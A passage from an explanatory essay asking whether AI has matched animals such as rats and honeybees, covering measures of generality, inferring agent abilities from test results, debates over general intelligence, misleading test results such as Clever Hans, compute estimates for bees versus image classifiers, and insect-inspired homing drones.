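Γ = 1/S

Suppose three agents face the same number of tasks at each of ten difficulty levels. Agent A passes every task up to level 5 and none above it. Agent B passes half the tasks at every level. Agent C fails every task at the five easiest levels and passes every task at the five hardest. All three score 50 percent and have a capability of 5, but only A is general.

| Agent | Score | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality Γ | Normalised generality γ |
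|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| B | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

An infinite score is awkward to compare with anything, which is why the researchers also define the normalised version in the last column. If the hardest task has difficulty q, a flat curve like B's has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ), and the worst possible curve, like C's, has twice that. The formula is:

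γ = −√[(S² − S²flat) / (S²worst − S²flat)]

The fraction under the root is −1 for agent A, so the formula works only if one takes the root of the fraction's absolute value and then restores its sign. That gives A a γ of 1.

B could be a specialist that can do every task involving sound and none involving pictures, or it could be guessing at random. Both would produce the same flat curve, so distinguishing them would require checking which tasks B passed and whether it passes the same ones next time.

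The measure also shows when ranking animals on a single ladder would make sense. If two agents are both perfectly general, the one with the higher capability passes every task that the other passes, so it can be ranked higher. Agent B, however, passes some tasks at level 9 that A cannot do and fails some at level 1 that A passes easily, so neither belongs above the other. Capability and generality also apply to a single individual, unlike the general factor that psychologists look for in groups of rats or mice. Adding a thousand copies of some odd program to the study therefore changes neither number, as long as the difficulties come from the tasks themselves.

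### Letters, pictures, smells and irises

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to results from people, other animals and AI systems. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue series of letters or fill in gaps. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns show how a high score can mislead. They did very well on capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that followed the kind of pattern they looked for but failed simple series that followed another kind.

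In a picture test, people, five macaques and six neural networks had to recognise a distorted image of an object and pick the matching picture from two. People were the most capable and the most general, and one of the networks came second in both, ahead of the macaques. Only the people and macaques always got more than 60 percent right on the easiest images. The images covered a narrow range of difficulty, so the ranking may not hold for harder or easier ones. On a set of elementary trial-and-error problems, however, simple reinforcement learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

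In one test, ten rats had to tell a new odour from one they had already smelled, with up to 71 earlier odours to remember. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of odours, and the rats' average normalised generality was only 0.28. Their curves were nearly flat because they did only slightly worse with dozens of odours than with a handful.

The number of odours probably isn't what makes this task hard for a rat, so the result doesn't show that rats are poor generalists. The researchers say it casts doubt on a fixed memory capacity beyond which performance collapses. A low generality score can therefore reflect a weakness in the agent or a mistaken assumption about what makes a task difficult. Orangutans scored much higher, at 0.74, on five tests of how they deal with physical objects, but there the researchers derived the difficulties from the orangutans' own results.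 This tends to raise the score, because whatever most of the animals pass counts as easy.

Which program ranks as most capable can depend on how difficulty is defined, even when the test items and the programs' answers stay the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. A neural network ranked first when they defined hard flowers as those that resemble flowers of other species, but a much simpler statistical method ranked first when they defined them as those that a decision tree needs many steps to classify.

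None of these tests included an insect, and there is no common unit for comparing the difficulty of letter series with that of smell tasks. The researchers conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals or the AI systems of 2021, but their results can't show whether any program is more general than a rat.

### Working out why an agent failed

A capability score also doesn't show why an agent failed. Suppose an agent has to reach food that has rolled behind a wall. It has to see the food, behave as though the food still exists once hidden (object permanence), remember which wall the food went behind, and get there. If the agent ends up in the wrong place, it could have failed at any of these steps. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) narrows down the cause by comparing results across many tasks.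 If the same agent copes with long routes and long delays as long as it can see the food, it most likely failed because it lacks object permanence.

Burden and colleagues first write down how each feature of a task should affect the chance of success. In their simplest model, the agent only has to reach food that is in plain view. Its chance of reaching the food depends on its navigation ability minus the distance to the food, with a penalty if the food starts behind the agent and an adjustment for any habit of veering left or right. An S-shaped function turns the result into a probability. If the ability is 3 and the food is straight ahead at a distance of 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 88 percent. At a distance of 5, the difference is −2 and the probability is 12 percent. The chance of seeing the food depends in the same way on the agent's eyesight and the size of the food.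 The model multiplies the two probabilities, because the agent has to see the food to navigate to it, and then allows for some random error.

The researchers use the model to infer an agent's abilities from its successes and failures. They start by treating every level of each ability as equally likely. After each result, they give more weight to the levels that made it probable and less to the others. This method, called Bayesian inference, gives an estimate of each ability with a margin of error. Together, the estimates form a profile of the agent that does not depend on how any other agent did.

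Burden and colleagues first tried this on 68 programs from a contest in Animal-AI, a virtual arena with tasks adapted from animal experiments. Two of the programs, Thursday and MadStorks, reached the food in 30 and 28 percent of tasks. According to the model, Thursday was the better navigator but had a much stronger tendency to go right, even when the food was on the left. The margins of error were wide for both. Still, the two programs probably failed for different reasons despite their nearly identical scores, so a developer would need to fix them in different ways.

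Nobody knew the true abilities of those programs, so the researchers could not check the profiles. They split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a large set of object permanence tasks. The other team had to work out what kind of agent each was from the results alone. Some agents had object permanence but also one specific weakness, such as falling into lava or turning left too often. Others could track hidden objects in only one type of task, and two lacked object permanence but used a strategy that imitated it.

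The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It was especially good at finding single weaknesses, and the model predicted success on new tasks better than an agent's overall pass rate did. The team did worse when an agent's weakness involved something the model left out. One agent could track hidden food under cups but almost nowhere else. The model had no term for the type of task, which led to the mistaken conclusion that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The mistake was reasonable because the cup tasks were the only object permanence tasks without platforms.

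The team missed both impostors. These agents went to where they had last seen the food, which was enough to pass 99 and 94 percent of the tasks. Only one type of task, taken from an experiment with day-old chicks, could expose them. The food rolls away, the lights go out, and in the dark the food changes course and ends up behind a screen. An agent that heads for the last place it saw the food falls into lava. But only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were of this kind, so an agent could fail all of them and still pass 98 percent overall. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks extra weight, which would help only if somebody has already thought of the shortcut.

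### Two definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its performance in all of them. Each environment's weight is 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. No general procedure can calculate K, and its value depends on the programming language, which somebody still has to choose. It would also be a strange test for a rat, because a cellar with a cat in it would presumably take a very long program to describe and so would count for almost nothing next to simple number games.

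In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this definition, the rats that learned to drive a car displayed intelligence, but a newborn zebra displays very little by running, because it inherited most of that ability. The definition suits comparisons with animals, which mostly learn from few trials and without instructions. But it requires an estimate of how much an animal inherits, and nobody knows how to measure that in the same units as a language model's training.

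### Is anything generally intelligent?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of goals and environments, and no correct list of them. One could weight each type of task and combine the results into a score, but another equally reasonable set of weights would give a very different score. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

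They use this to warn against drawing large conclusions from single results. A picture classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, but optical illusions show that people have blind spots too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high IQ score is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, even if such scores correlate with wider abilities in people.

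The weights given to different tasks are arbitrary, but they affect the ranking only when each system is better than the other at something. If one system does at least as well as another at everything, and better at some things, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A living cockroach ranks above Brooks's robot Genghis in more or less this way. A rat and a bee can't be ranked this way, and neither can a rat and a language model. So some pairs can be ranked, but animals and machines can't all be placed on one scale.

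Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that generality is always relative to a chosen set of goals and environments. For a claim about rats, the relevant ones are those of a rat's life. People can still argue about whether swimming matters more than sampling food, but a machine that could do neither would not match a rat on any sensible weighting.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even human intelligence is not general. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and people don't notice what they can't do. By this account, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess, because it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him. People call him good only because they compare him with other people.

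Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, replied that LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and say it would make little difference if it were true, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

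That is surely correct, but it makes the standard useless for comparisons. Measured against all possible problems, a person, a rat and a thermostat can each handle practically none. LeCun must have a narrower set of tasks in mind when he places AI below a cat. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks that have "utility", but they don't define utility, so they haven't settled which tasks count either. They also think protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs. That may well be good advice for engineers, but a rat has to do all its tasks itself, and the question here is whether a single machine could replace the whole animal.

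Some people hold almost the opposite view, that animals are highly general but not very intelligent. They say that someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and that much the same is true of a human and a chimpanzee. Animals cope with the physical world in real time by constantly predicting what they are about to see and feel and correcting themselves when they are wrong, whereas a language model works through text. Proponents add that a mouse's brain is built much like a human brain, only smaller, so an artificial mouse would need little more than scaling up to reach human level.

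In the toy example, a mouse would be like agent A, but with a lower limit. There is some reason to expect evolution to produce such animals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that if three tasks come up equally often and bring equal rewards, a species that masters the two easy ones will do better than one that masters only the hard one. In nature, though, tasks don't come up equally often. A nutcracker that has hidden thousands of seeds needs an extraordinary memory for places far more than it needs most other skills.

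This view also risks being circular, because animals are general by definition if "easy" means whatever animals can do. If people decide what is easy instead, then pulling in a coiled string and pushing aside two tabs in the right order are both easy, yet most of the bumblebees in those experiments failed. The view is more plausible for mice than for bees, and the argument from brain structure doesn't apply to insects, whose brains are built very differently from ours. Scaling up an artificial mouse would also require building one first, which nobody has done.

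Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a very similar claim about language models in October 2023. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared these models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. Later computers were much better but no more general. So one camp describes mice as general but not very capable, and the other described the chatbots of 2023 the same way, because the two camps have different tasks in mind.

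In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the bolder claim in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, they require breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those fields). They don't require a mind that works like a human one, or perfection, since no person is perfect. They describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. They said that the best models had reached the first two. AI's results in mathematics since then have brought the third much closer.

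Chen and his co-authors also reject the idea that learning slowly counts against a system. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This directly contradicts Chollet, who considers the quicker learner more intelligent.

Chen and his co-authors don't think general intelligence needs a body. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body, and that bodies may matter because they let an agent respond to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story found it inconsistent that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but dismiss it as bias in favour of humans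 when critics mention tasks that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that many people reserve for the human level.

Story's objection is the most relevant to animals. Even if Chen and his co-authors are right about human-style general intelligence, it doesn't follow that AI has reached the level of a rat, because their list doesn't include climbing, hiding or finding the way home in the dark.

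People disagree just as deeply about how to measure difficulty. Proving a theorem is hard and opening a door is easy if difficulty means the effort a person needs. On that scale, an AI system that proves theorems but can't manage doors looks like agent C, which fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones. If difficulty means the computation a task seems to need, opening doors may be the harder task, and the same system looks more like agent A. This is Moravec's paradox again, and it is a paradox only if one assumes the human scale of difficulty. For a claim that AI has reached the level of a rat, the most defensible choice is to take the tasks from the rat's life and rate their difficulty by what makes rats fail. The test of smell suggests that finding out what makes rats fail will take a lot of work.

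### When a test misleads

Even on well-chosen tasks, an agent may pass or fail for the wrong reason. Dogs have done both in tests of object permanence. In one test, a person puts a toy in a small container, carries it behind one of several boxes, secretly leaves the toy there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that goes to the right box seems to have worked out where the toy must be. In 2004 Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues reported that dogs succeeded only when the person had left the container next to the right box, so they may just have been searching near the container.

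In 2009, József Topál and colleagues described a misleading failure in dogs. A person hid a toy several times behind one screen and then, in full view of the dog, behind another. Many dogs kept going back to the first screen, as though they had lost track of the toy. They made this mistake much less often when the person hid the toy without looking at or talking to them. The dogs had apparently been paying too much attention to the person, so their failure was weak evidence that they didn't understand that the toy still existed.

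The most famous misleading success is that of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell's account of a lecture she gave to AI researchers in 2025, retells the story. An official inquiry in 1904 found the horse's abilities genuine, partly because Hans could perform without his trainer, which ruled out fraud. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for tiny changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Questioners made these unknowingly, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

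Researchers who study animals look for the simplest trick that would pass their test, then add a trial in which that trick fails. In the chick-style task, for example, an agent fails if it just goes to the last place it saw the food. Researchers can take a similar precaution with language models by changing details that shouldn't matter. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, beat people at most of a set of analogy puzzles, such as working out how to change one string of letters if another changes from abc to abd. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT-3 and some later models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a new order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Those models are now old, but the method can be used on any model.

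It also helps to know how an agent got the right answer. Chollet designed visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, and in late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 percent of one set. Mitchell's group then gave o3 and two other models simpler puzzles of this kind and also asked them to state the rule. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. The remaining rules were either wrong or fitted the examples only through an accident of their design. Both models and people can describe their own methods badly, but the gap suggests that a correct answer was weaker evidence of understanding in the models.

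Failures need the same scrutiny. The models that did well on Chollet's puzzles received the coloured grids as rows of numbers, and Mitchell notes that no model had done well when it received them as pictures. A researcher who tried only pictures would have concluded that the models couldn't infer the rules, when much of the difficulty was in seeing the grids. The usual remedy is a control task that makes all the same demands except the one in question. Burden and colleagues included versions of their tasks in which the food stayed in view, because if an agent can't reach food on a ramp when it sees it, failing to reach hidden food there doesn't show whether it has object permanence. They also point out that experimenters can usually assume a chick wants food and knows how to walk to it, but have to check both with an artificial agent.

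Even careful controls can miss something, so other laboratories have to repeat the experiment and look for other explanations of the result. Mitchell's example is a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill after it got help. When the team moved the bounce to the scenes with the unhelpful puppet, the babies preferred that puppet. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 with new experiments, arguing that the second team's puppets had not made the climber's goal clear enough. In 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no preference for either puppet. Mitchell says that tests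 of AI rarely get this kind of scrutiny.

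## Has AI matched a honeybee?

Honeybees are a good candidate for an animal that AI has already matched, because their brains are tiny and experimenters have tested their eyesight on tasks that programs can also attempt. In *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?*, Eleni Shor (2021) compared bees with an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, and estimated how much computing each needed to make one choice. Shor, then an intern at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was checking an assumption in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the world. Cotra expected AI capable of this to need roughly as much computing as a human brain. As evidence, she claimed that vision programs were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing.

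### Flowers, stems and landscapes

Shor took the bees' results from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and three colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze of three chambers in a row and saw a sample picture on the back wall of the first. It flew through a hole in the picture into the second chamber, where it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the far end of the third. These showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Each had a tube in the middle, and the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water.

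During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample, as in Giurfa's Y-shaped maze. The experimenters changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures every ten minutes. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees landed first on the matching picture 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. They did equally well with two sets of new pictures.

In a harder test, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, and only one was of the same kind, such as a different landscape. The bees still chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, although nobody had trained them to group pictures by kind. They also succeeded with pictures in shades of grey, so they weren't relying on colour alone. They may have used something as simple as the horizon, which ran across every landscape, and Zhang's team did not claim they had a human-like concept of what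 the pictures showed.

The bees scored no better when the correct picture was an exact copy, so grouping pictures by kind was apparently not what limited them. Shor suspects the limit was their eyesight. From where the bees made their choice, each picture would have had an effective resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels, which would reduce a landscape to a few coloured smears.

### A classifier from 2019

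The most similar test for programs used photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in a hundred categories, from aeroplanes to cats. Each program was given one labelled photograph from each of five categories and had to assign another photograph to the right category. The bees' task was the reverse, with one example and several options. Programs scored between about 70 and 90 percent. Shor chose the program closest to the bees, a 2019 classifier by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues that scored 72.8 percent.

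Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing among four, so Shor lowered the bees' score to about 55 percent. The adjustment treats each choice as a set of yes-or-no judgements with a fixed error rate. For example, a bee might judge each picture separately and be wrong 21 percent of the time. If it then picks at random among the pictures it judged to match, or among all of them if it judged that none did, it will choose correctly about 60 percent of the time with four pictures and 54 percent with five.

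The classifier's lead of 18 points is less decisive than it looks, because the bees had to tell apart two very similar kinds of flower. But programs have since widened their lead. Image models of 2025 and 2026 can usually learn a new category without any change to their weights. Developers first train them on a vast number of pictures, from which the models learn to turn any picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. To add a new kind of flower, a user supplies one or a few labelled pictures, and the program gives each further picture the label of the example with the most similar list. Language models that accept images can also work from labelled examples in their input.

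Such a model could probably tell a plant stem from a landscape without any further examples, because its training data included thousands of both. A fair comparison with the bees would need invented categories that aren't in the training data. Even then, it would be surprising if the bees did better.

Bees still seem to learn from fewer examples. Lee's classifier was trained on tens of thousands of labelled photographs, and its developers had designed it for exactly this kind of test. The bees learned what the maze required in about 80 visits and then did something slightly different from what they had learned. But as Shor says, nobody knows how much they already knew about flowers and landscapes from evolution.

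### How much computing does a bee use?

Brains don't do arithmetic the way computers do, so Shor asked how many operations a computer would need to imitate a bee's brain closely enough to perform the same tasks. The estimate assumes that a bee has a million neurons, joined by a billion *synapses*, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. It borrows the other figures from a report by Joseph Carlsmith on the human brain. Each synapse passes on a signal about 0.3 times a second, at a cost of 10 operations per signal, and working out when a neuron should fire costs 10,000 operations per neuron per second:

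Synapses: 10^9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10^9 operations per second

Neurons: 10^6 × 10^4 = 10^10 operations per second

That makes 1.3 × 10^10 in total. Shor counted only a third of this, about 4 × 10^9, because the mushroom bodies contain about a third of the bee's neurons and seem to handle much of its vision and learning. Based on the experimenters' timetable, each visit to the maze took at most about 30 seconds. Shor assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that the choice itself took five seconds, which gives 2 × 10^10 operations per choice.

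For the classifier, Shor started from a similar but deeper network that needs 5 × 10^8 operations for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, and scaled this down for the smaller number of layers and the smaller picture:

5 × 10^8 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10^7

Shor's formula has 122 where it should have 112, which brings the result down to about 2 × 10^7. The slip hardly matters. Either way the bee seems to use about a thousand times as much computing as the classifier, but this gap depends heavily on guesses about the bee:

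| Share of the brain | Time per choice | Bee's operations per choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 5 seconds | 2 × 10^10 | 1,000 |
| One third | 30 seconds | 1.2 × 10^11 | 6,000 |
| One third | 1 second | 4 × 10^9 | 200 |
| One tenth | 5 seconds | 6.5 × 10^9 | about 300 |
| One hundredth | 5 seconds | 6.5 × 10^8 | about 30 |
| One hundredth | 1 second | 1.3 × 10^8 | about 6 |

The total depends much less on the number of synapses than on the computation each neuron requires. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, infer from the fruit fly's brain that a bee has fewer than half a billion synapses, but halving Shor's figure lowers the total by only about 12 percent. Carlsmith's range for each neuron runs from 100 to a million operations per second. The thousandfold gap shrinks to 17-fold if all his figures are at the low end and grows to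 about 90,000-fold if they are all at the high end.

The classifier's figure is probably also too low. Shor scaled it from a network that shrinks each picture to a quarter of its width before most of its computation, whereas Lee's network starts at full size. A rough layer-by-layer count gives about 5 × 10^8 operations per picture, which would cut the gap to a factor of 40. A bee also has to look at five pictures on every visit, and allowing the classifier five pictures per choice would cut the gap to a factor of eight. The bee's figure is too uncertain to tell which of the two is more efficient.

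### What the bee does with the rest of its brain

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety, made a more basic objection in the comments under Shor's post. He argued that a program trained for a single task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many things. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the classifier only has to sort photographs. Shah thought bees would probably cope better than the classifier with very different kinds of picture, such as stylised drawings. He also suggested that a bee might recognise the right picture 90 percent of the time but choose it only 60 percent of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else.

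The last suggestion fits the bees' results quite well, because a wandering bee would do equally badly with identical pictures and with pictures of the same kind. Poor eyesight would also explain this, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Shah guessed that a transformative AI system might need a twentieth of a human brain's computing power, rather than the thousandth that a naive reading of Shor's figures would give.

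Shor largely agreed that the comparison was "stacked against bees", and said their many other abilities were probably its largest source of bias. Putting the thousandfold gap into Cotra's forecast moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2035, but Shor, unsure of the result, recommended moving it only to 2045. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison leaves out the computing needed to train the classifier, though it also leaves out the bee's evolution.

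### A program that looks at flowers like a bee

Lee's classifier takes in a whole photograph at once, whereas a bee inspects a flower bit by bit as it flies past. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues built a program at the University of Sheffield that imitates this scanning (*A neuromorphic model of active vision*, 2025). The simulated bee moves sideways past a pattern and takes five overlapping snapshots of it. Simulated neurons then condense the snapshots, with delays that make the signals from all five arrive together. Only 50 neurons carry the result to a simulated mushroom body, where a single output neuron determines whether the bee accepts or rejects the pattern.

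The researchers first showed the program 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes without reward. Its connections adjusted until each of the 50 neurons responded best to an edge at a certain angle moving in a certain direction, as some neurons in real insects do. The researchers then trained it with rewards and punishments, which changed only the connections in the mushroom body.

Twenty simulated bees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. When they scanned the whole pattern, they were right a little over 60 percent of the time. When they scanned only the lower half, as bumblebees tend to do, they were right at least 96 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 70 percent when they scanned too fast and to 60 percent when they stayed still. The program also learned to tell one human face from another but, like real honeybees, could not do so when the faces were upside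 down. A version with only 36 of the connecting neurons still did better than chance on faces, but one with 16 failed.

Real bees can also learn patterns in which lines at different angles fill the four quarters of a disc, but the program could not learn these. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need longer and more flexible scans, and perhaps a working memory to combine information from each part.

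The journal *eLife* published the referees' comments on an earlier version of MaBouDi and colleagues' paper. One referee warned of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the researchers knew that bees scan, designed a network around scanning, and found that it worked best when it scanned. The referees also objected that the paper repeatedly called the model the minimal circuit for these tasks, although the researchers had varied only the number of neurons in one layer.

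The program is good evidence that a very small network can do several things bees do with patterns, but it doesn't show how bees do them. The University of Sheffield's publicity piece, *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, quotes co-author Lars Chittka as saying that the team determined "the minimum number of neurons required" for difficult visual tasks. The team found a number that was enough for one particular design, which may not be the minimum.

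### Flying home

A machine that matched a bee would also have to fly, which is hard at roughly a bee's size because it can carry very little weight in sensors, computers and batteries. Engineers have built insect-sized robots that hover, turn somersaults, perch and recover from collisions, but for years these depended on sensors or computers elsewhere in the room. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that carries its own sensors and flight computer. A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram. The robot's processor has some spare capacity for processing images and planning a route, but its builders have not yet added either.

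Somewhat larger drones can already find their way home with methods borrowed from insects. Bees and ants use two. In *path integration*, the animal tracks the direction and distance of each stretch of its journey to keep a running estimate of where home is. Errors in this estimate add up, so insects also remember what places look like and correct the estimate when they recognise a view.

*Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone that retraces its route by combining path integration with stored views. On the way out, it takes a panoramic picture every metre or two. It averages each column of the picture to get a single line of light and dark, then keeps only the broadest variations along that line, so each view takes up just 16 bytes. On the way back, the drone uses path integration to get close to where it stored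 the last view, moves until what it sees matches that view, and then heads for the one before.

Path integration saved the drone a lot of memory. When the drone relied on views alone, it needed a stored view every 25 centimetres, because matching works only close to where the drone took the picture. With both methods, it stored a 56-metre route in 0.65 kilobytes, about as much memory as a hundred words of plain text. But the drone could only retrace its outward route, while a bee flies straight home. Van Dijk and colleagues also doubt that insects work in the same way, since insects mostly use views and path integration at the same time.

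In May 2026 the same laboratory at Delft University of Technology published a method that does let a drone fly straight home. Before a honeybee starts foraging, it makes one or more short flights around the hive, apparently to learn what the surroundings look like. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that does the same. The drone took panoramic pictures near its starting point and used path integration to label each one with the direction and distance of home. The researchers then trained a small neural network to estimate that direction and distance from the picture alone.

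After that, the drone could fly away, return in a straight line using path integration, and use the network to correct its position once it was close. In simulations with realistic errors, learning less than 4 percent of the total flight area was enough to catch 99 percent of returning flights.

On trips of 30 to 110 metres, indoors and out, the real drone always got back to within half a metre of home, with networks as small as 3.4 kilobytes. In a large open field, the researchers had to put out objects as landmarks and use a 42-kilobyte network. The drone came home on four of five flights there in light wind and two of four in strong wind. Gusts tilted the camera, and glare from the sun spoiled some pictures. Honeybees find their way back from several kilometres away.

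Ou and colleagues mostly trained the network on a laptop after the learning flight, although training on the drone also worked in a small indoor arena. The drone knows only one home and cannot take a shortcut between two other places. Unlike insects, it does not search when it gets lost. Within those limits, imitating insects worked well, and the method needs about a thousandth of the memory that a detailed map of even a modest area would need.

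### Should robots have insect brains?

Marshall and Barron argue that an insect's brain is a better guide to building autonomous robots than the *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A bee finds flowers, brings back pollen and nectar, coordinates with its nest-mates and helps to raise the next generation, all with fewer than a million neurons. It can fly without practice and can navigate after about twenty minutes of flights near the hive. They say transformers need enormous amounts of data, and that even a small one can use 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory when it runs, which is a lot for a robot.

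They attribute the difference to structure. Before training, the parts of a transformer are much alike, whereas an insect's brain has separate regions for particular jobs. One region processes the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which insects use as a compass. Each region needs far less computation because it can rely on regularities in the kind of information it handles.

The argument is strongest for small robots with a well-defined job, where the Delft drones support it. But comparing a bee's twenty minutes of flying with a transformer's entire training leaves out what the bee inherited, and Marshall and Barron themselves say that evolution has "pre-trained" animal brains. Copying the finished brain would avoid repeating that evolution, but it would require understanding the brain much better. Their claim that transformers don't reason also looks much less plausible now than when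 they made it.

The Delft drones are only partial support, because the engineers copied bees' behaviour more than the structure of their brains. The drones learn the way home with a conventional image-processing network. In a comparison by Ou and colleagues, a method modelled on the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain, did not yet perform as well as this network.

James Marshall also has a financial reason to prefer insect brains. He was chief scientific officer of Opteran, which sells insect-inspired navigation software for robots, according to *Opteran*, the University of Sheffield's announcement of £2.1 million in funding for the company. In that announcement, Opteran forecast that its approach would challenge deep learning in 2021. IQ Capital (2022), one of the investors, announced a further $12 million and promised "the third wave of AI". Marshall lists his post at Opteran on the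 first page of his paper with Barron. He is also the senior author of the Sheffield model of bee vision, but the university's press release about that model introduces him only as the director of a research centre. Opteran stands to gain if robot makers believe his argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Putting the parts together

One of Shor's readers suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour somebody could reproduce by combining existing programs in one drone. The answer is probably a fair amount. AI is now better than bees at sorting pictures, and a drone can find its way home over a few hundred metres on a calm day. If the drone didn't have to be as small as a bee, it could carry a good camera, a recent image model and the Delft homing network. It would probably recognise flowers better than a bee does and return to its charger when its battery ran low.

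Nobody seems to have built even this much. Ou and colleagues' drone comes closest. It flies, learns its surroundings and gets home, but the researchers decide where it goes in between, and it doesn't search for anything on the way. The Sheffield program learns which patterns bring a reward, but it has no body and cannot choose where to look. The flapping-wing robot has the most bee-like body of the three but cannot yet interpret an image. Simulated fruit flies have both a body and a nervous system, but both exist only in a computer.

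The hypothetical drone also could not forage like a bee. It could not land on a swaying flower, extract the nectar, notice that a patch was running dry, or return to a dark, crowded nest and tell the others where to look. Engineers could presumably add some of these skills one at a time. A bee needs no such additions when it meets a new problem. Bumblebees learned to pull strings and roll balls with the same brains they use to find flowers.

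## How do AI agents perform on tests built for animals?

The bumblebees that pulled strings and rolled balls faced problems new to their species, so a fair comparison would give machines unfamiliar problems too. *Animal-AI*, the virtual arena whose contest entries Burden and colleagues analysed, does roughly this. Its designers turned tests that psychologists had used on apes, crows, chicks and other animals into computer games, and kept the games secret until the competing programs were finished. The arena therefore tests the ability to cope with something new better than a picture maze or a homing flight does, but almost no real animals have been tested in anything like it.

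### Inside the arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fenced square arena with a tiled floor and simulated gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a ball one-fortieth as wide as the arena. It can roll forwards or backwards and turn left or right, but it cannot jump, fly or hold anything. It gets a picture from a single camera at its position and a reading of its speed.

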